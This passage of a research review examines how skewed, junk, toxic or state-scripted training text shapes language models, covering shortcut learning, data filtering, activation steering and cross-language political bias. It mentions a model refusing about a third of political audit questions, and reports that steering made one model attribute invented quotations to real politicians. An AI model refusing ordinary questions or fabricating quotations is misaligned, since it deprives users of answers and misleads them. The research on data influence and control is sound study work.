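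For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which learn to remove artificial noise from a picture. The classifier adds noise to a new picture and picks the label under which the model removes that noise best. The table gives accuracy on the harder tests. "Best alternative" is the best of three discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts, none of which used group labels.

| Benchmark | Harder test | Standard discriminative | Best alternative | Generative |
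|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | New hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst region, different period | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 46 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. On ordinary test data, it was also more accurate than the standard classifier on three of them. On CivilComments, the only text benchmark, its accuracy was 79.8%, against 90.6% for the standard classifier.

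Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the classifiers from scratch so that differences in earlier training data could not explain the results. The one exception was a pretrained network that compressed the images for the diffusion models. To check its effect, they tried a simpler compression method. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost double the discriminative figure, while accuracy on Camelyon's new hospital rose to 93.8%.

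Their explanation is that a generative classifier has to model the whole input. Knowing that a picture shows a man does little to predict its pixels, so training keeps pushing the model to learn about hair as well. To test this, they measured how strongly individual comments in CivilComments affected training. The effect of majority-group comments soon vanished in the discriminative classifier, while in the generative one the effect of both groups stayed about equally strong throughout. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, so model size did not explain the results.

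The generative classifier also learns the shortcut, however. To find out when it gives the shortcut little weight, Li, Kumar and Pathak made artificial data with three kinds of feature. A core feature equals +1 or −1 according to the label, plus random noise. A shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The remaining 1,024 features are pure noise. The researchers compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the data for each label.

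When the core feature had little scatter (a standard deviation of 0.15), the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority cases when the scatter was 0.6, or when the noise features varied little. So its advantage depends on a reliable core feature and on enough noise to mislead logistic regression.

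The scatter determines how much the shortcut affects the answer. By Bayes' rule, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds on its label by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while a core feature with value x and scatter σ multiplies the odds on the positive label by e^(2x/σ²). With a scatter of 0.15, the core feature's factor is so large that the shortcut almost never changes the answer. With a scatter of 0.6, values of x near zero are common, and a classifier that knew all the probabilities exactly would get about 16% of the minority group wrong, against 1% of the majority. This classifier has the best possible average accuracy, partly because it uses the shortcut.

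### Evidence that they do not

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, an ICML workshop paper. They objected that the artificial test by Li, Kumar and Pathak had favoured the generative side. Linear discriminant analysis assumes bell-shaped data, and the test data was mostly bell-shaped. Its solution also comes directly from a formula, whereas logistic regression has to approach its solution gradually and may stop at a poor one.

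They therefore compared two small neural networks of nearly equal size, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, and trained both by the same gradual procedure. The artificial data again had a core feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and noise. This time the discriminative network had the higher overall and worst-group accuracy, whether training data was scarce or plentiful. As they added up to 64 noise features, the generative network's accuracy fell close to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. A second pair of networks, built from the transformer design that language models use, gave similar results.

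For a test on real language, they had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most skewed version of the training data, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. They compared BERT, as the discriminative classifier, with a generative classifier built on GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and nearly zero for GPT-2. (The overall figure presumably comes from reviews where style still matched sentiment. If the styles had been evenly mixed, each group would hold about a quarter of the reviews, and failing on one would limit overall accuracy to about 75%.)

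Kasa and colleagues also used CivilComments, where the groups depend on whether a comment is toxic and which identity it mentions, such as Muslim or female. Among large models trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 42.2% for BERT and 36.7% for the generative GPT-2. Among pretrained models, it was 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for GPT-2.

The smallest generative model scored zero on its worst group, which the paper describes as complete failure. Its overall accuracy of 88.6% and its other scores match what it would get by labeling every comment harmless. It seems not to have learned the task at all, so this result is poor evidence about shortcuts.

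### Why the results conflict

Four of the five benchmarks in the favourable study are images, while the unfavourable study used text, but this difference probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. An earlier paper, *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), found that generative modelling gave no protection on images of coloured digits. In the training data, a digit's colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and its shape only 75%. With the colours reversed, a standard classifier was 17.8% accurate and one with a generative component 13.2%. The paper also reports that p(x | y) classifiers did just as badly in another test.

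The digits fit the conditions that Li, Kumar and Pathak set. Colour multiplies the odds by 9 and shape by only 3, so when the two conflict, the exact probabilities favour colour by 3 to 1. A generative classifier that prefers the more reliable feature will therefore choose colour, which is the shortcut.

Generative classifiers have also resisted shortcuts in text. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) studied the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a popular dataset for this task, a classifier that reads only the second sentence gets about 70% right, because the people who wrote the examples left clues in it. Asael and colleagues trained a model to generate the first sentence from the second sentence and the label. They treated all labels as equally likely beforehand, so that the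 second sentence alone could not favour any of them. Their best generative model scored 70.8% on the ordinary test and 73.2% on examples where the clues point to the wrong label, while a discriminative model scored 90.8% and 81.0%. The generative model no longer used the shortcut but was less accurate on both tests. Further discriminative training recovered most of the accuracy but brought back some of the bias. The method also requires knowing which part of the input contains the shortcut.

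The two artificial tests may disagree because of the choice of methods and the role of noise. The strength of the shortcut can't explain the disagreement, since the shortcut was right 90% of the time in both. Noise gives a discriminative method more ways to memorise its training examples, but it also gives a generative method more to model, and a small network may use its capacity on features that don't matter. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the generative method suits the data.

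The choice of baseline matters on real data too. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's main comparison on CivilComments, the discriminative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%. When they replaced it with a discriminative classifier that used the same network as their generative classifier, worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. This 17.6-point difference is larger than the generative classifier's lead in the main comparison.

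Another likely factor is how each team chose which version of a model to report. Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives the most weight to the common label, while Li, Kumar and Pathak weighted both labels equally. If 88.6% of comments are harmless, a lenient classifier that clears 97% of them and catches 40% of toxic comments is 90.5% accurate, while a strict one that clears 80% and catches 75% is only 79.4% accurate. Equal weighting favours the strict classifier, and Kasa and colleagues' score favours the lenient one. Their generative classifier was 90.0% accurate overall and Li, Kumar and Pathak's was 79.8% accurate, so the two teams may have made this trade-off differently. If toxic comments make up the worst group, that would account for much of the gap between their worst-group accuracies of 36.7% and 61.4%. It would not explain the differences between classifiers within either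 paper, because each team used one rule for all its classifiers.

No later experiment appears to have settled the dispute. Kasa and colleagues leave open when generative modelling reduces reliance on shortcuts and when it increases it. A useful next step would be to run both teams' classifiers on the same data under both selection rules.

### How a chatbot classifies

When someone pastes a comment into a chatbot and asks whether it is toxic, the model reads the comment and then predicts the answer. It does not compare how probable the comment would be under each label. Its training was generative, but its answer comes from p(y | x), as in a discriminative classifier. Researchers build small classifiers of this kind by putting the label at the end of each training text instead of the beginning. The model then learns

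p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x),

and needs to read a new text only once, however many labels there are. Kasa and colleagues call such a classifier pseudo-generative, a term that *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) also applies to models that fill in hidden words. "Label-last" is a plainer name for the version that resembles a chatbot.

The two teams also disagree about label-last classifiers. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same network on CivilComments in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when it learned only to predict the label, 35.4% when it also learned to predict the text before the label, and 61.4% when the label came first. In their experiment, learning to predict the text did not help the minority group unless the model also used Bayes' rule to classify comments. Kasa and colleagues found that label-last classifiers did better than label-first ones at every model size they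 tried. The table shows their worst-group accuracies for the same task, leaving out the smallest models.

| Classifier | Medium, from scratch | Large, from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative (BERT) | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Generative, label first (GPT-2) | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| Label last (GPT-2) | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The pretrained label-last model, which is the closest to a chatbot, did worse than both pretrained BERT and the large label-last model without pretraining. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gap of more than 13 points between the last two figures in the bottom row is less likely to be, and it goes against the idea that broad pretraining protects minority groups.

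A developer can also use a pretrained language model as a label-first classifier, by computing how probable a comment is after words such as "This comment is toxic". *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) tested this with only a few labelled examples per task. The best label-first version was more accurate than the best version that predicted the label directly, by 3.1 points on average and 7.2 points in the worst case. The worst case is the least favourable wording of the labels and choice of examples, not the group of people for whom accuracy is lowest, so the result is about reliability more than fairness.

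All of these experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots. The largest text classifier used by either Li, Kumar and Pathak or Kasa and colleagues had about 137 million parameters, while GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many. The experiments also concern a shortcut in the labelled examples for one task, which is different from a skew in who wrote a pretraining corpus.

The favourable results therefore give little support to the claim that chatbots tolerate skewed data, and the unfavourable results do not refute it, because both come from a way of classifying that chatbots do not normally use. A company that wants to moderate comments with a language model should measure errors separately for each group. The large label-last model in the table was 92.1% accurate overall but wrong about 46% of the comments in its worst group.

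## What happens when large models are trained on low-quality or toxic text

To test the claim that large models lose little from low-quality text, Mohri and colleagues pretrained models on web text with and without filters. They conclude that, with enough computation, models do best when the text is not filtered. Experiments on small classifiers can't settle the claim because it concerns pretraining.

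### Unfiltered web text

They wanted to know how good a model a given body of text can produce if computation is unlimited. For each version of the text, they trained many models of different sizes for different numbers of steps and took the lowest prediction error any of them reached. Training on all of Common Crawl would have taken too much computation, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. The models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and most were trained on the same text several times.

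The main comparison used the 670-million-token sample and five filtered versions of it, from the stop-word rule to DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues measured error on three collections of fairly clean English: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written texts.

With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on the four most lightly filtered of the five filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on all five, and larger models reached that point in fewer training steps. Scores on three sets of easy questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

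The unfiltered sample still did better than the strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, when Mohri and colleagues reran DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb recipe had left. They reran it because the filter had kept only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so little for a model with a billion parameters that the shortage alone might have explained the worse result.

This result doesn't show that junk text is harmless. The filters also discarded useful text, and a model large enough to learn from it might perform better overall even if the junk hurt it a little. So the comparison may reflect the loss of useful text as much as the model's tolerance of bad text.

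### How much computation it takes

Models need more passes through a larger unfiltered sample to beat the RefinedWeb version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass for a sample of 670 million tokens, three for 2 billion and ten for 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters beat the RefinedWeb version on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

From these measurements, Mohri and colleagues project that the full 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl would beat its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

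Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the projection implies a model size. One version assumes 600 training tokens per parameter. At 10³⁰ operations, this gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole crawl about 42 times. The other version assumes only four passes, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. It's somewhat reassuring that such different plans need similar amounts of compute, but both extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. The projection also doesn't cover DCLM-Baseline, a much stricter filter than RefinedWeb.

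Filtering therefore still makes sense for developers with today's budgets. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes through a heavily filtered dataset can beat a single pass through a collection ten times larger. Ten passes through the smaller dataset take the same amount of training as one pass through the larger one. The finding is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' result because they let each model train for as long as it kept improving.

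### Junk added on purpose

To separate the effect of junk from the effect of lost text, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample. One was random strings built from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters. The other was additional web documents with their words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

The shuffled text clearly hurt the smallest model, but at 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the most extreme beat the pure sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The random strings contain nothing to learn, and most mixtures with them didn't beat the pure sample, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

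Shuffled text probably helps because it comes from documents the model would not otherwise have seen. Shuffling the words of "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same passage. The random strings are therefore a cleaner test of tolerance, and large models did fairly well on it.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size helps. Text comes from several tasks, and each task has its own rule for turning inputs into outputs. The inputs of different tasks never overlap, so it is always possible to tell which task an input belongs to. The predictor is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can hold at most r independent patterns. Its lowest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

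σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ,

where σ₁ to σₖ measure how much each of k patterns contributes to the outputs, from largest to smallest. The best predictor learns the r largest patterns and misses the rest. If r is at least k, it misses nothing, and junk costs it nothing.

The formula also suggests that a model too small to learn every pattern will miss those of the rarest writers first, while a large enough model need not miss any. This supports the tolerance argument. If the tasks have unrelated outputs and equally strong rules, each σ² is proportional to the task's share of the text. Suppose junk makes up 60% of a corpus, A's writing 35% and B's writing 5%. A predictor with room for two patterns learns the junk and A's writing, but not B's. Either filtering out the junk or using a bigger predictor would make room for B's writing.

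However, the mathematical model assumes unlimited data and inputs that always reveal their task. Either assumption may fail for a small group whose text is scarce or hard to recognise.

### Errors that size does not remove

The experiments support only the first half of the hypothesis that language models resist covariate shift but not conditional shift. Random strings and shuffled pages change the mix of inputs, but a large model can keep them separate from ordinary prose because a few words are usually enough to recognise them. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements on ordinary-looking pages to be much more harmful, but they didn't train a model on such pages.

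They looked instead at how common such statements are. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero.

Textbook subjects are a favourable case because few people have a motive to write falsehoods about the material in a genetics exam. The check did not cover claims about unpopular minorities, for which the ratio could be much worse.

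Mohri and colleagues also show that a filter helps against falsehoods only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct passages than of the incorrect ones. Suppose that 90% of the relevant passages give the right answer. A filter that keeps half of the correct passages and a tenth of the incorrect ones raises that share to 98%. But a strict filter that selects by style, and happens to keep 2% of the correct passages and 4% of the incorrect ones, lowers it to 82%. A filter such as GPT-3's, which scored reliable and unreliable news about equally, would barely change the share of correct news.

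Mohri and colleagues trained a 330-million-parameter model on the ordinary sample plus twice as much shuffled text. Averaged over whole documents, it predicted ordinary text better than a model trained on the ordinary sample alone, but this advantage disappeared on the first token of each document. This is the one result they don't expect larger models to improve.

Before the first token, a model has no information about whether a document is shuffled. Suppose a word makes up 1% of all words but begins 10% of ordinary documents. If there are two shuffled documents for every ordinary one, the best estimate of the probability that a document begins with that word is (10% + 1% + 1%) / 3 = 4%. A larger model can't improve on this, because it has the same lack of information.

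Mohri and colleagues consider this degradation unimportant, since most uses of a language model involve more than a few tokens. That seems right for junk text, but not for a skew in who wrote the corpus. A long prompt can make it clear that the text is ordinary English without revealing whose view the user wants. As with the question about shoes, a base model's default answer should then follow the shares of A and B in the corpus. Post-training could change that default, but scale alone probably would not.

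This is an inference from the first-token result. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction error and scores on a few question sets, not the views the models express or how the models treat different groups. For example, about 72% of the tokens in their sample failed the English filter, but they tested the models on English, so we don't know how much keeping those tokens helped people who write in other languages.

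### The cost of removing toxic text

Toxic text is a different problem from junk because it is often fluent and models may imitate it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured the downsides of filtering it out. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They identified toxic documents with Perspective API, a tool trained on human ratings of online comments.

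Stricter toxicity filters led to models that wrote less toxic text. But these models were also worse at recognising toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples, and worse at answering ordinary questions. The table compares models trained on some of the versions of C4 with a model trained on the full dataset.

| Text removed | Text left | Average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
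| Most toxic, strict threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
| Most toxic, moderate threshold | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, lenient threshold | 98% | +0.2% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the toxicity filters may have done harm simply by leaving less data. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores went up when they removed a similar amount of low-quality text, and also when they removed the least toxic text. Toxicity filters may also do harm by removing a lot of good prose. Toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, and books were the most toxic part of the Pile but also scored well on quality. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

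Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) report in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that filters against harmful content make vulnerable groups even more underrepresented. This is consistent with the audits of blocklists.

### Toxic text and later control

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should focus on whether a model can recognise toxicity, since they can curb toxic output after pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim that toxic training text makes toxic output easier to curb.

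In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, while the amount of C4 text stayed the same. Up to a share of 20%, base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text.

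Li, Chen and colleagues then steered the models away from toxic text by changing their internal activity. In each of 30 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens), they found the direction of activity associated with toxic text and pushed the activity the opposite way while the model wrote. In the table, toxicity is Perspective API's rating, from 0 to 100, of how the models continued prompts about 13 demographic groups and other subjects. Error is the prediction error on ordinary web text, a rough measure of how much steering damages the model.

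| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on data with 10% 4chan text was less toxic under weak steering than the model trained without 4chan text was under strong steering, and it had a much lower prediction error. The benefit was greatest at about 10%. At higher shares, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text.

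How much the 4chan text helped depended on the method of control. Instructing the model to be respectful reduced its toxicity to 29.1 with 10% 4chan text and to 32.1 without it. After training on preferences between answers, the figures were 27.5 and 38.9. After training on sample answers alone, the 4chan text made hardly any difference, with figures of 37.6 and 39.3.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, on a scale from 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same line). If toxicity and informality had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one step away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 of a step away from informality. With an overlap of 0.2,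 the side effect would be a quarter as large.

To test whether more data about a feature reduces its entanglement, researchers trained a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, making some features rarer than others. The rare features were the most entangled. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average.

The evidence that this happens in Olmo-1B is less direct. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head. On average, these were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the model with none, although more of the heads were highly accurate. The table doesn't fit the explanation perfectly either. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's error by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model, but it should have done less damage to the 4chan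 model if lower entanglement were all that mattered. The same setting seems to have larger effects on the 4chan model, both wanted and unwanted, though the trade-off is still better overall.

The strategy also works only if someone applies the steering. A base model released without it would be more toxic than one trained without 4chan data.

### Viewpoint and dialect

Li, Chen and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for anything besides toxicity. It may not carry over neatly to viewpoint or dialect. Most developers agree that a model should be less toxic, so they know which direction to adjust it, but they have no such agreement about politics. With dialect, the aim is usually to support it, since speakers may want the model to use their dialect well when they ask for it.

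A model's political viewpoint can be steered. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, the direction ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. Steering the model one way along this direction made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise, while steering it the other way produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting attention heads can shift models' politics in several languages.

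However, removing the partisan direction did not reliably make the model neutral. Its description of Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but it completed the Medicare prompt with a criticism of the policy, and its answer on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that one direction may not capture everything partisan in the model. Steering also led the model to attribute invented quotations to real politicians. A developer who can push a model left or right may therefore not be able to undo a skew with the same method.

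*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African American English and their standard English translations. All six favored standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in the dialect. Under the tolerance argument, a dialect cue should shift a model towards writing like people who use that dialect, so this result counts against it. But all six models had gone through post-training, so the preference may not come from the pretraining corpus.

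The same study steered the models along a direction calculated from 7,000 pairs of tweets. This improved their preference for matching dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did and largely preserved their fluency in standard English. The models had therefore learned more about the dialect than their default preferences suggested.

Neither experiment varied the pretraining text, so neither could show whether more text from a group makes its views or dialect easier to steer towards. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it would. It finds that models are much more likely to represent a factual relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals, as a simple direction if the terms often occur together in the pretraining data. If viewpoints work similarly, views that are rare in the corpus,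 and so most need steering, will be the hardest to steer towards.

### When the text is missing

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied what happens when a developer removes a whole subject from a model's training. They aimed to keep dangerous knowledge out of models and used medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained a classifier to mark the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, then pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters without training them to predict those tokens. In the most thorough version, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so the models never saw them.

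With this version, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Token filtering lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to about the level of guessing. Performance dropped slightly in biology but not noticeably in other subjects.

The gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text widened with model size, whereas the gap that Mohri and colleagues found with junk text narrowed. This makes sense because a larger model has more capacity to store useless patterns separately, but that capacity can't help it learn things its corpus doesn't contain.

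The filtered models still answered medical questions, sometimes fluently, but one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. If a corpus contained almost nothing by B's members, a user who asked about their customs might get an equally confident made-up answer, and would have no easy way to tell that it was wrong.

However, even a small amount of text on a subject can have a large effect on what a model learns about it. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents instead of individual tokens, passing mentions of medicine remained in other documents. The largest model was then equivalent to one trained with about a 30th of the computation, compared with a 7,000th when they removed tokens. That is still a large loss, but it suggests a big difference between a group that is scarce in the corpus and one that is absent.

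Unlike filtering out toxic text, filtering out medical text did not make the models harder to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models pretrained without the medical tokens did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. A toxic remark is harder to recognise because it often uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

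But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, although they could tell medicine from other subjects. Similarly, a model trained on very little writing by group B might recognise that a user belongs to B but treat all of B's members as alike.

If a developer keeps a small group's rough or offensive writing, the model may pick up unwanted habits, which steering and post-training can reduce, though with some drawbacks. Those methods have little to work with if the writing is discarded, and the only real remedy is to find the text again and train on it. This favours keeping the group's own writing in doubtful cases, but not keeping everything that others write about the group, because a large model can learn a plausible falsehood as easily as a fact.

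## How skewed text shows up in a model's opinions, defaults and knowledge

Governments that control their press produce large amounts of one-sided text that looks like ordinary news. If models learn from this text as readily as from any other, their answers about politics should reflect its slant. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six linked studies, five of them on China.

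### State-coordinated news in a Chinese corpus

The researchers started with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that appear to follow central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for documents that share many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched.

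Research assistants checked the threshold for a match by reading pairs of documents. Among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and another in 95%. Most of the matched documents share a passage with a scripted article rather than reprint all of it, and the passage is often on a page with other material. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of this text.

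The share was higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, where 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that the matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Wikipedia, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they used the same method to search for text shared with Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to 1.

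Outsiders cannot search the corpora of commercial models, so the second study tested for memorised phrases. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A completion counted even if more than a third of its characters differed, which is a fairly loose criterion. The result suggests that the models were trained on state-coordinated text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their opinions.

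### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics, dates and lengths, and a third on ordinary Chinese documents from CulturaX. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English. Using GPT-4o, they compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

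After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web documents still gave the original answer.

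The other two copies also became more favourable, though less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and only the difference between the copies is due to the scripts. The experiment also exaggerates what happens in normal training. Recent training text influences a model more, and the scripted articles came last, in a language the model had barely been trained on. A commercial developer would mix them with trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues present the study as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of its size. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

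The shift was largest for questions asked in Chinese. It was smaller in other languages, though still strong in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. This pattern suggested a way to look for the same effect in commercial models.

### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, then asked nine research assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

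The results behind that second average varied somewhat. When language models judged the answers, they also tended to pick the Chinese-prompted ones about Russia and North Korea. A fifth study used real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the difference between the languages remained.

The gap was bigger in larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if scale protected models from this kind of skew. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6% and 84.0%.

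The mixture formula helps explain this. The language of a question is a strong cue about who is writing, and a capable model responds by answering more like people who write in that language, as the tolerance argument predicts. But the Chinese state influences what is published in Chinese by supplying articles and censoring criticism, so a question in Chinese leads the model towards the skewed text instead of away from it.

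A more innocent explanation is that people writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do. To test this in the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, and asked about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. National pride alone would make most governments look better in their own language, but the advantage was largest where the press is least free. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were less favourable.

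The pattern mostly held when Waight and colleagues replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so the models were not simply more positive in certain languages. The pattern is still a correlation, and countries without a free press may differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text their languages have online. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but that state influence on training data is the best explanation of all six studies together. They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments set out to influence models.

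### The replication on newer models

Companies had largely retired the models in the paper by the time it came out, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much more favourable the answers are in its own language. The team reports in *Model Audit* that every model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese.

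The gap between a model's answers in different languages is an imperfect measure of how much skewed text has influenced it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, answered more favourably in Chinese in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. A developer could also close the gap by having every question translated into one language before the model answers, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would leave the influence in place.

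Refusals make the new results harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the *Cross-National Audit*, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. The team excluded refused questions from the new results, whereas in the original paper they had judged refusals like any other answer.

The newer models also completed many more of the state-coordinated phrases, but this comparison is shaky because the tests differed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team gave the newer models a stricter instruction, to continue the text directly and without commentary, and raised the answer limit from 64 tokens to 256. A match anywhere in the answer counted, so longer answers had more chances to contain one. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable, and the state phrases again did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

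### Left and right in open corpora

Researchers can study political skew more directly in models whose training data is public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the data behind three open model families, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

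| Training data | Stage | Labelled left or right | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 4.5% | 2.3 |
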